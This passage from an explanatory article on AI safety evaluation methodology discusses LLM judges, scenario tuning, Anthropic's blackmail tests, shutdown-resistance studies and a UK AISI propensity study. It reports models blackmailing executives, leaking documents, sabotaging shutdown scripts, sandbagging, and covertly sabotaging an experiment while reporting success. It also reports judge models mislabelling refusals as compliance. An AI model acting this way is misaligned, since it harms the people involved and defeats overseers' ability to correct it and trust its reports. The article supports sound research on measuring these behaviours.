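If people label a sample of the transcripts, a team can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the formula for p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this method, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

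corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 31% becomes 0.21 / 0.7, or 30%, which is the correct rate. With 100 transcripts, the correction increases the standard error from 4.6 points to 6.6. The standard error rises to 7.5 points if the team estimated sensitivity and specificity from 100 human-labelled transcripts each. Even with unlimited judged transcripts, the uncertainty from those 200 human labels would leave a 95% confidence interval about 14 points wide.

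Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the behaviour is more common in the labelled sample than in the test data, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. In a steering study, this assumption may be false. If a team applies the error rates from unsteered text to the garbled text above, the correction changes the observed 32% to 31%, although the true rate is 20%. This increases the false rise from 8 points to 11, because the formula divides the error by J.

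Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, they differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction. That judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology it was 0.09 and 0.38, so the judge did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers. A correction that assumed equal errors could then produce a confident negative estimate when the true difference was positive.

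The remedy is to have people label outputs from both conditions. A team can then correct each condition's rate separately, or use a method that starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts. Suppose people find the behaviour in 20% of a labelled sample of steered transcripts, while the judge flags 32% of that sample and 34% of a much larger one. The simplest version of this method gives 20 + (34 − 32), or 22%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version stayed reliable as the gap in judge quality between conditions grew, while applying the same error-rate correction to both conditions eventually did worse than no correction.

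### How much the judge's settings matter

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges under systematically varied settings. In one task, the judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, using three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. The researchers converted every score to a 1–7 scale and compared it with ratings from 10 to 15 people per sentence. In the other task, the judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct.

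Most designs came close to the human ratings, with an average bias of 0.11 points. But changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The largest shifts came from rating toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because judges treated zero as neutral. A harmless sentence should score −3 on that scale, and a score of 0 is equivalent to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the other scales, the choice changed toxicity ratings by just 0.07 points on average.

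On the question-answering task, the judges' accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the kind of error they made varied much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and differed by up to 56.1 points between models.

These shifts in leniency have a much smaller effect on a reported rate. A judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. At 81.3% leniency, it wrongly accepts about 17 answers and wrongly rejects 4, so it overstates the share of correct answers by about 2 points. At 52.4%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Changing the prompt therefore moves the measured rate by about 2 points, and a 56-point gap in leniency would move it by about 4. Differences this small could still matter if the steering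 effect is also small, especially if a team tried several prompts and kept the most favourable.

Safety judges probably vary more than the judges in this task, which were given the correct answer alongside the one they were marking. For most items, the researchers also treated the judges' own consensus as the truth, which favours high accuracy. On the 47 items where the judges agreed least, changing only the model changed 36.5% of verdicts on average.

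### When judges disagree about harm

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two judges that each flag a random 5% of transcripts will agree on about 90% of them, simply because both usually say "harmless". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is interpreted similarly and can handle more than two judges.

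In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses from GPT-4o mini, without reference answers. About 300 responses concerned regulated advice, such as financial advice, or automated decisions, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar topics. Each judge answered yes or no on six criteria. The table shows the results for English.

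| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: α | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

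The judges agreed about helpfulness on 90% of responses in both categories, but α was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. They agreed on whether the advice was safe no more often than expected by chance, partly because they used different definitions of "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted the advice. The researchers have to decide which definition they want, and using a more capable judge would not settle this.

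Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results don't show which judge was right. Their judges were also mostly small or older models, and newer ones may agree more often.

### Noisy verdicts and stable averages

Judge models can often disagree about individual answers and still give nearly the same overall result. Pan, Barron and colleagues (*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, 2026) steered a small Llama model to emphasise one of four values, such as social justice, when answering questions about climate. They also developed a correction that stops the steering vector for one value from promoting the others. A judge compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and decided which emphasised a given value more, or called a tie. The net effect was the steered answers' win rate on the target value minus their average win rate on the other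 three.

DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed on only 59% of 7,200 comparisons (κ = 0.393). But the best method had a net effect of 15.25% under DeepSeek and 15.42% under GPT-4o. Its gain over the uncorrected version was also similar, at 11.3 and 11.7 points.

Random errors can make two judges report similar win rates while disagreeing on many individual comparisons. Suppose the steered answer truly wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons, and each judge independently gets a random 20% of the verdicts wrong. Each will report a win rate of about 56% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), but they will agree on only about 68% of comparisons, a κ of 0.35. The averages match because each judge's errors mostly cancel over many items. Both averages are still 4 points too low, so a match does not prove that either judge is accurate. If both judges favoured long answers, they could agree on an average that was badly wrong.

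The match to within 0.2 points was also partly luck. Across the nine methods Pan and colleagues tested, the two judges' scores differed by about 2 points on average. The uncorrected version of one kind of vector scored 1.5% with DeepSeek as the judge and 8.1% with GPT-4o. The correction improved that vector's score by 2.3 points with DeepSeek and worsened it by 2.5 points with GPT-4o, so a team could have chosen the judge that made its method look better.

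The wording of the question also affected the results. Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek compare corrected and uncorrected answers directly on 50 items, chosen to balance those that had favoured each side. They used three questions, all reasonable ways to measure the same thing. The judge preferred the corrected answer on 40% of items when asked which answer placed more emphasis on the value, 48% when asked which expressed the value more strongly, and 66% when asked which prioritised it.

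### Indirect blackmail

A judge can apply its instructions perfectly and still miss the behaviour that readers care about. Prism, a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on evaluations, found an example in a public version of Anthropic's blackmail test. Prism mainly studied GPT-4.1, an older model that blackmails often. The test's headline scorer counted a response as blackmail only if it included an email to the executive, it contained the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and a grader model judged that the executive had received a threat.

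GPT-4.1 sometimes told a sympathetic colleague about the affair and urged him to put pressure on the executive. In one set of 120 transcripts, the headline scorer flagged all 72 in which the model pressured the executive directly and none of the 39 in which it worked only through other people.

This blind spot made some prompt changes look much more effective than they were. In one experiment, Prism removed three instructions, including one that encouraged the agent to work independently. In another, it told the agent that reviewers would read its private reasoning. Prism then had another language model check the outgoing emails for any use of the affair as leverage.

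| Measure | Instructions removed (50 runs per condition) | Reasoning monitored (80 runs per condition) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline scorer | 78% → 26% | 85% → 60% |
| Grader model alone | 98% → 62% | 96% → 83% |
| Leverage aimed at the executive | 74% → 26% | 81% → 55% |
| Any use of the affair as leverage | 96% → 90% | 94% → 86% |

Removing the instructions cut the headline blackmail score by 52 percentage points, but the agent used the affair only 6 points less often. If every response the scorer flagged did use the affair, the scorer caught 81% of responses that used any kind of leverage when the instructions were present, and 29% after they were removed. The scorer's rules had not changed, but the agent had switched to a form of pressure they did not cover.

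A researcher could defend the narrower definition, since telling a colleague about an affair is not blackmail in the usual sense. But then the claim should be that the agent makes fewer direct threats. Prism's conclusion that the agent was just as willing to use leverage was also too strong. The drops of 6 and 7.5 points were not statistically significant, but with so few runs, the data are also compatible with true drops of 15 points.

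Prism worked without human input from its first instruction to its main report, and no person labelled the transcripts. An AI agent labelled 24 of them, though the report describes this as a human check. A different company's model labelled all 120 transcripts in the same set, and its labels mostly matched the judge's, which is some reassurance.

The investigation also produced a false alarm. With a judge whose κ against its validator was 0.52, removing an instruction appeared to cut Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%. Prism repeated the experiment with 60 runs per condition and a judge whose κ was 0.80, and found rates of 78% with the instruction and 75% without it.

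An accurate judge can have a low κ when almost every transcript contains the behaviour, because chance agreement is then high. In the set of 120, the judge for any use of leverage had no false positives and missed only 11 of 116 cases, but its κ was 0.39 because chance agreement was already 85%.

### Checking judges against people

Many researchers never compare their judge with human judgement. Fewer than 8% of text generation papers that used a judge model explicitly validated it this way, according to an analysis that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite.

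Pan and colleagues did run such a check, on 240 comparisons. The judge agreed with the majority human label with a κ of 0.51, while the three people who labelled every item agreed among themselves with a κ of 0.41. These figures suggest that much of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the question. They do not show that the judge is better than a person, because a majority label is less noisy than an individual one. People also chose the steered answer on the target value 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it, so the improvement did not depend on using a language model as the judge.

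Researchers also make choices when they validate a judge against human labels. Pan and colleagues excluded one of five annotators, whose labels had almost no correlation with those of the other annotators or the judge. It is reasonable to exclude someone for disagreeing with the other annotators, but not for disagreeing with the judge, because that makes the judge look more accurate. Pan and colleagues disclosed the exclusion. A team can avoid the problem by setting the exclusion rule before it compares any annotator with the judge.

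Measuring a judge's sensitivity to a rare behaviour requires a larger or more carefully chosen sample of labelled transcripts. If 5% of transcripts show the behaviour, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 of them. A sensitivity of 80% estimated from 10 transcripts has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Adding transcripts that the judge flagged would supply more cases but make the judge look more sensitive than it is, unless the team reweights the sample. The labelled set should include both steered and unsteered transcripts, and the annotators should not know which are which.

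## Choosing the scenarios in agent tests

An agent test with a good judge and a sensible metric can still give a misleading rate of misbehaviour, because the researchers also write the scenario. A first draft rarely makes a capable model misbehave, so researchers usually revise it until the behaviour appears. This means they choose the scenario partly for its result, much as researchers running a sweep choose a layer for its score.

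### How researchers arrive at a scenario

Anthropic reports that, for its 2025 blackmail test, researchers repeatedly changed the prompts to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to do harm and less likely to do something benign, such as accept being replaced. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a post quoted in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*.

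Several of the changes removed harmless options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him, so getting him fired would not help. Anthropic wanted any misconduct to take a single form that it could count and compare across models. This worked only partly. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Kyle's wife about the affair while posing as an automated security system, which is harmful but isn't blackmail.

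Anthropic also lists the drawbacks. Real deployments usually offer choices besides harm or failure. The prompts put the important facts close together, which may have led the models to treat the affair as something they were supposed to use.

*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a March 2026 guide by researchers who had built more than 20 test scenarios, recommends running a new scenario on several models and treating it as not ready if none of them shows the behaviour. This suits the guide's purpose, which is practice in working out why a model did something. But discarding the scenarios where no model shows the behaviour raises the average rate across those that remain.

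### Existence, rate and cause

A researcher who sees an agent blackmail someone might conclude that the behaviour can occur, that it occurs at a certain rate, or that it occurs for a certain reason. Each conclusion needs a different set of scenarios.

One scenario is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, however long the search took. But the researchers need to run the chosen scenario again, because a long search also produces more false positives. Suppose a team tries 300 drafts with 10 runs each, and its judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. The team will get about 30 false hits even if the agent never misbehaves. It could catch almost all of them by running the flagged scenarios again.

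A claim about how often an agent misbehaves in use needs scenarios that represent that use:

overall rate = Σ w(s) · r(s)

Here s is a type of situation, r(s) is how often the agent misbehaves in it, and w(s) is its share of the agent's work. Suppose one session in 100,000 resembles the blackmail test and the agent misbehaves in 96% of those, but in only 0.01% of all other sessions. Then 100,000 sessions would include about one incident from the blackmail-like situation and ten from ordinary work. Running the blackmail scenario more often gives a more precise estimate of r(s) for that scenario, but doesn't measure w(s) or how the agent behaves in other sessions. Testing ordinary sessions wouldn't easily give the overall rate either, because 100 of them would probably contain no incident. Extreme scenarios are therefore useful for finding failures, but their failure rates don't predict how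 often the agent will misbehave in its actual work.

A claim about what causes an agent's behaviour requires at least two versions of a scenario that differ only in the supposed cause. One such pair shows the effect of the change in that setting. A general claim, such as "threats of replacement make models blackmail people", requires the same comparison in many settings.

### What Anthropic's variations show

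Anthropic's study gives strong evidence that models could blackmail without being told to. The researchers had tuned the prompts on two Claude models, so the others served as a kind of held-out test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs. The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* reasonably cites the consistency across models as evidence against p-hacking, but it wrongly puts every model above 80%. The rates ranged from 96% down to 9% for Qwen3-235B and about zero for Llama 4 Maverick, which reached 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

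The rates depended heavily on which version of the scenario the researchers ran. The table shows five of the 16 models, with 100 runs in each cell.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking documents: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
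| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

A paper that used only the first column would rank Qwen3 as far safer than Claude Opus 4, while one that used only the last would rank it as more dangerous. Smaller changes to a scenario also affected the results. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals in the leaking scenario, and the leaking rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy. In the main blackmail scenario, telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

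In a more extreme scenario, the agent could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic reported results for only 10 models in this scenario. It excluded models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of control runs, which gave them no motive for letting the executive die. These models had probably misunderstood the situation. This exclusion is easier to trust than most because it depends on the control runs and not on the result of interest.

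The controls without a threat or a goal conflict support the claim that these two factors led to the misconduct, but they don't show why a threat had this effect. Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. An explicit goal in the prompt can also account for much of the misconduct. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested four older models with and without a long-term goal and with and without added pressure. With the goal, the models schemed in 74% to 81% of runs, and adding pressure made little difference.

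Anthropic has weaker evidence on whether models behave differently when they think a situation is real. Its researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model blackmailed 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was a test. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. The added instruction also greatly reduced blackmail. Even if the model blackmailed in every run where it gave no verdict, the overall rate was at most 30%, compared with at least 86% without the instruction.

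### The follow-up on newer models

Anthropic has since changed how it trains its models. Adding tool definitions to training exercises that had been plain chats, for example, substantially reduced agentic misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in the original scenario, but the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. The suppression may also have changed other things, as any steering vector can.

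The original scenario therefore no longer reveals much about new models, and Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in their summer 2026 study. They wrote new scenarios and ran them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and colleagues of the model under test. They read the transcripts and picked out the clearest failures. They ran the finished scenario 20 times per model to estimate how often each failure occurred.

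In one scenario, the agent had to run a training experiment it had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for instance by replacing the required data file with zeros and reporting success. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of secret sabotage is 34% to 74% for Gemini and 0% to 16% for a model that never did it.

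These intervals don't account for the search. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version that would have triggered the behaviour. Tuning can't fully explain Gemini's result, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 was the other main target and never sabotaged the experiment covertly. It intervened without permission in 8 runs but told the team each time.

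Revising a scenario can also lower the rate of misbehaviour. In early drafts of a scenario about a misleading safety claim, a human colleague played a more active part and Claude Opus 4.5 leaked confidential information more often. It leaked nothing in 20 runs of the final version. Lynch and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would leak on its own initiative, so the change makes sense. A team interested in how agents respond to worried employees could have kept an earlier draft.

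The study's best causal evidence comes from an experiment on judge models. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds and asked other models whether it had complied. They varied only a sentence about how the labels would be used. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly labelled refusals as compliance in 74% of calls when it was told that the correct label would train future models not to refuse, and in 3% when it was told that the wrong label would have that effect. Since the transcripts were the same, the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

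The experiment is less useful for comparing companies because its transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important. The researchers did not search equally for topics that might sway other models. A limit on reasoning length also affected the results. It cut off some of Claude Opus 4.8's calls before the model reached a label, so its figure was only 50% at first.

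### Anecdotes, controls and hypotheses

Some researchers think the field relies too much on striking scenarios. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers recorded such combinations without working out how often similar ones would arise by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

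Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a well-known story about GPT-4, which reportedly hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied about being blind to get past a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing for the model. The full transcript is not public, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model received.

Critics also object to missing or weak controls. One study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, compared models told to give wrong answers with models told to give right ones. The difference shows that models follow instructions, which was already known. Other studies test no clear hypothesis and only report that a model sometimes behaves imperfectly. Models make random mistakes, so some imperfect behaviour is expected even without bad intent. In a study of cheating at chess, for example, the researchers counted some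 unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although a bad move would look the same.

A harmless cover story could serve as a control. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another dessert is better. If it wavers as much as a model told both to finish a task and to shut down, the wavering in the shutdown scenario probably comes from conflicting instructions and has little to do with survival. This comparison would take little effort to run, and either result is possible.

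The usual reply is that one case is enough to demonstrate a dangerous failure. Anthropic was looking for harmful behaviour that could occur, and *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that such findings are valuable even when the prompts are unlikely and took hundreds of attempts. Summerfield and colleagues answer that one case may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repeated observation can show which.

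That answer works well against the TaskRabbit story but poorly against the blackmail study, in which several models did the same thing in most of 100 runs. Their other point about the blackmail study is harder to dismiss. A scenario built to block every alternative shows little about how often models would blackmail anyone in practice, and Anthropic agrees. The forum post suggests measuring how long people take to elicit a behaviour. Researchers could also publish how many drafts of a scenario they tried and the rate of the behaviour in each. Readers currently can't tell whether a failure appeared in the third draft, which would be more worrying, or the three hundredth.

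### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The longest argument about a single scenario began in 2025, when Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 and two other OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it.

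Critics pointed out that the models had conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. Palisade tried clearer wordings, which reduced the sabotage but didn't end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when the prompt said to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a different result. The team rebuilt the scenario and ran each prompt 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then ran the last three versions in the table 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini. The table shows how often the models failed to comply.

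| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 93% | not reported |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 16% | not reported |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 0% | 0% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the task is finished | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's 93% is not comparable with Palisade's 79%. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem, including attempts to save work or submit answers early. Some of what Google DeepMind counted as resistance was an attempt to comply. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it interpreted that as the way to accept a shutdown, so the team's clarified prompt also told it to keep asking for problems.

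In 33% of the non-compliant runs without the advance warning, Gemini's written reasoning suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With the warning, there were far fewer non-compliant runs, but the proportion was 89%. A person in an escape room who is told that taking a key will end the game might also look for a way around the rule.

The DeepMind team revised its prompt until the behaviour disappeared, using the same freedom that other researchers use to make a behaviour appear. To check that the prompt was not merely fitted to Gemini, the team tried it on the two OpenAI models. It also tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the scenario, where they worked less well than the DeepMind prompt. So the two groups' results differ at least partly because of how they worded the priority of shutdown.

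Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), confirmed how much the wording matters. It ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the task. The rates varied greatly between models and with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were also less likely to follow this instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which is surprising because developers generally want system prompts to take priority.

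Schlatter and colleagues report that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. The confidence interval of 96% to 98% rules out luck as the explanation. But 97% is the highest rate they report under such an instruction, and DeepMind's 0% comes from a prompt revised to prevent the behaviour. Quoting either number alone would give a poor picture of how these models respond to shutdown.

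### What clarified instructions prove

The two groups agree more than the headlines suggest. Palisade's paper attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, and the DeepMind team found that models always complied once the task was done. Both results count against a strong drive to survive for its own sake.

These results don't rule out a weak preference to keep running. The DeepMind team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced, but only with the prompt that had already brought resistance to zero. A model that slightly prefers to keep running but cares much more about clear instructions would comply every time in that test. The prompt with 16% non-compliance would have been a more sensitive test. Palisade added a warning to a less decisive prompt, telling the model that it would never run again, and resistance rose in every model it tested. However, that warning is so unrealistic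 that the models may have taken it as a cue to role-play. The DeepMind team accepts that a mild preference is possible and concludes that this scenario is too noisy to measure it.

People also disagree about whether the task-based explanation is reassuring. In the discussion under the DeepMind analysis, one commenter argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what safety researchers have long feared. The commenter reasoned that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model could find this reason to resist shutdown in each new task, and developers can't write a rule against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that a model which reliably puts a stated rule above its task is much less dangerous than one with lasting goals of its own. More runs of the shutdown scenario won't settle this, because the two sides mostly accept the same account of what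 the models did and differ over whether stated rules will keep working as models improve.

A similar argument followed a sandbagging test in which models read in a document that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* reports that clearer instructions cut deliberate failure from 60.5% to 4.2% in DeepSeek R1 and from 31.6% to 0% in o3. It concludes that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the behaviour.

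The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the revised versions changed several things at once. The researchers removed a misleading sentence, but they also lengthened the document and either marked the passage about consequences as for developers only or moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom. The models may have understood the user better, or they may have paid less attention to the consequences. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to make each change on its own and repeat the comparison in other scenarios. After a reader challenged the conclusion about o3, they wrote in the comments on a companion post, *Why did my model do that?*, that they regretted phrasing it so strongly, since they could not see o3's full reasoning.

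## Estimating causes of behaviour across many scenarios

Comparing two versions of a scenario that differ in one feature can mislead researchers about the cause of misconduct if that feature was present while they tuned the scenario. Suppose a team writes a scenario in which a company plans to shut down its agent, and the agent behaves well. The team revises the emails and instructions until the agent misbehaves, then removes the shutdown threat, sees less misconduct and concludes that the agent has a drive to preserve itself. *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), points out that the team should expect a drop even if threats make no difference in general.

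### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues call this mistake circular analysis, a term from neuroscience. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select something and then measure it. MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, published a simulation in which two conditions had the same true effect. Selecting a brain region and measuring it with the same data produced a significant difference between the conditions (p < 0.01). The difference disappeared with independent data, just as a lucky sweep result disappears on held-out questions.

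Independent data would not solve the problem for the team with the shutdown scenario. The misconduct rate in each draft depends partly on features that affect it with or without the threat, such as a vague rule, and partly on quirks of how the threat fits the rest of the text. Suppose the threat has no effect on average, so the mean rate is 30% with or without it, and the two parts vary independently between drafts, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the team writes 20 drafts with a threat and keeps the one with the most misconduct, its rate will be about 56% on average. Half of the 26-point excess comes from the quirks. Removing the threat replaces them with new quirks that add nothing on average, so the rate falls to about 43%.

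This is regression to the mean, in which a case selected for being extreme usually looks less extreme on a related measurement. The 13-point drop is real in the chosen draft, and thousands of new runs would confirm it. But it isn't evidence about threats in general, since the team could have found other drafts in which removing the threat raised the rate. A simple check is to change something irrelevant, such as the company's name. If that also reduces misconduct, the misconduct probably depends on the scenario's exact wording.

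### Varying twelve factors independently

Järviniemi and colleagues had to tune their scenarios because the first ones typically produced no misconduct. They built 11 scenarios from six basic situations. In one, a spam filter can misclassify a security alert about an AI. In another, a Slack assistant can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. They then defined 12 factors and, with a few exceptions, built all of them into every scenario. They call six of the factors strategic because these affect whether misconduct would serve an agent's goals.

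| Strategic factor | What varies | Non-strategic factor | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the agent a goal | Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt discourages unwanted actions |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's aims conflict with the agent's | Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people |
| Threat | Replacement, another threat or none | Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task |
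| Oversight | Whether people will review the agent's actions | Filler | How much irrelevant material there is |
| Efficacy | Whether misconduct would achieve its aim | Date | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can read the agent's reasoning | Reasoning tag | The label around written reasoning |

For every run, the researchers chose a value for each factor at random, independently of the others. Runs with a threat therefore have, on average, the same mix of goals, instructions and dates as runs without one, so comparing the two groups isolates the threat's average effect. The same runs also provide data on the other 11 factors. The factors allow about 7.4 million combinations, far too many to run, but a random sample is enough to estimate each factor's average effect. The sample is less informative about how factors interact, though the researchers tested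 a few combinations and found no significant interactions.

They also changed how they tuned, testing each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors and looking for changes that raised the average rate. If the team in the example had scored its drafts on an equal mix of runs with and without the threat, it would have favoured both kinds of quirk equally, and the false drop would have averaged zero.

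But in the real study, Järviniemi and colleagues used an uneven mix to see more misconduct, with goal conflict in 75% of runs and a goal instruction in 89%. In the example, a 75–25 mix would only reduce the false drop from 13 points to about 7. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but don't consider it major, and their results partly support that view. They sampled efficacy just as unevenly, with misconduct able to succeed in 85% of runs, yet efficacy had little effect. A large bias from tuning should have inflated that effect too. They also tried only about a dozen revisions in some scenarios and a couple in others, which left less room for selection than the 20 drafts in the example.

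### The regression and its main results

The full study contains 628,653 runs on 23 models, with GPT-5 as the judge. Järviniemi and colleagues analysed them with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of misconduct from the 12 factors:

P(misconduct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b sets the baseline for one model in one scenario, and c₁(F₁) is how much the chosen value of factor 1 adds to the log-odds. If the baseline rate is 10% and a goal conflict multiplies the odds by 1.5, the rate rises to 14%. A second factor of the same strength would raise it to 20%.

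The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to narrow that range. The prior put each c between about −2 and 2. With few cases of misconduct, the estimates mostly reflect the prior, so the researchers left six models out of one comparison.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, its summary of the study, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict had the largest effects among the strategic factors, each multiplying the odds of misconduct by roughly 1.5. Of the clear effects that either factor had on one model in one scenario, 92% were increases in misconduct. Threats, which feature heavily in the blackmail and shutdown debates, had less consistent effects. Among the non-strategic factors, models responded most to instructions to avoid unwanted actions or to consult people.

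Whether misconduct would succeed made little difference to whether the agents chose it. This is some evidence that they weren't choosing it for its consequences, but the clues about success were subtle and the agents may have missed them.

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the regression with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, all 12 and none. They measured how much each group improved the fit (the log-likelihood) over the version with none:

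strategic share = (A − B + C) / (2C)

A is the improvement from the strategic factors, B is the improvement from the non-strategic factors, and C is the improvement from all 12. If A, B and C are 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share is 55%. The strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most models, and slightly over half on average.

This even split depends on which factors the researchers included and how bluntly they wrote them into the scenarios. UK AISI accepts that other factors might have given a different split. Randomising the factor values prevents researchers from picking a convenient combination, but they still choose which factors to vary.

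UK AISI also concludes that earlier cases of misconduct partly reflect genuine misalignment. That seems too strong, because an agent that simply follows its prompt would also respond to a goal in the prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues more cautiously say the study gives no direct evidence on such deeper questions. In the post *methodology for inferring propensities of llms*, a member of the team argues that Anthropic's blackmail test showed that safety training can fail badly, but not that it fails for the reasons theorists of misalignment predicted. The team wanted evidence on those reasons, and the post describes the study as only a first step.

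### One influential scenario

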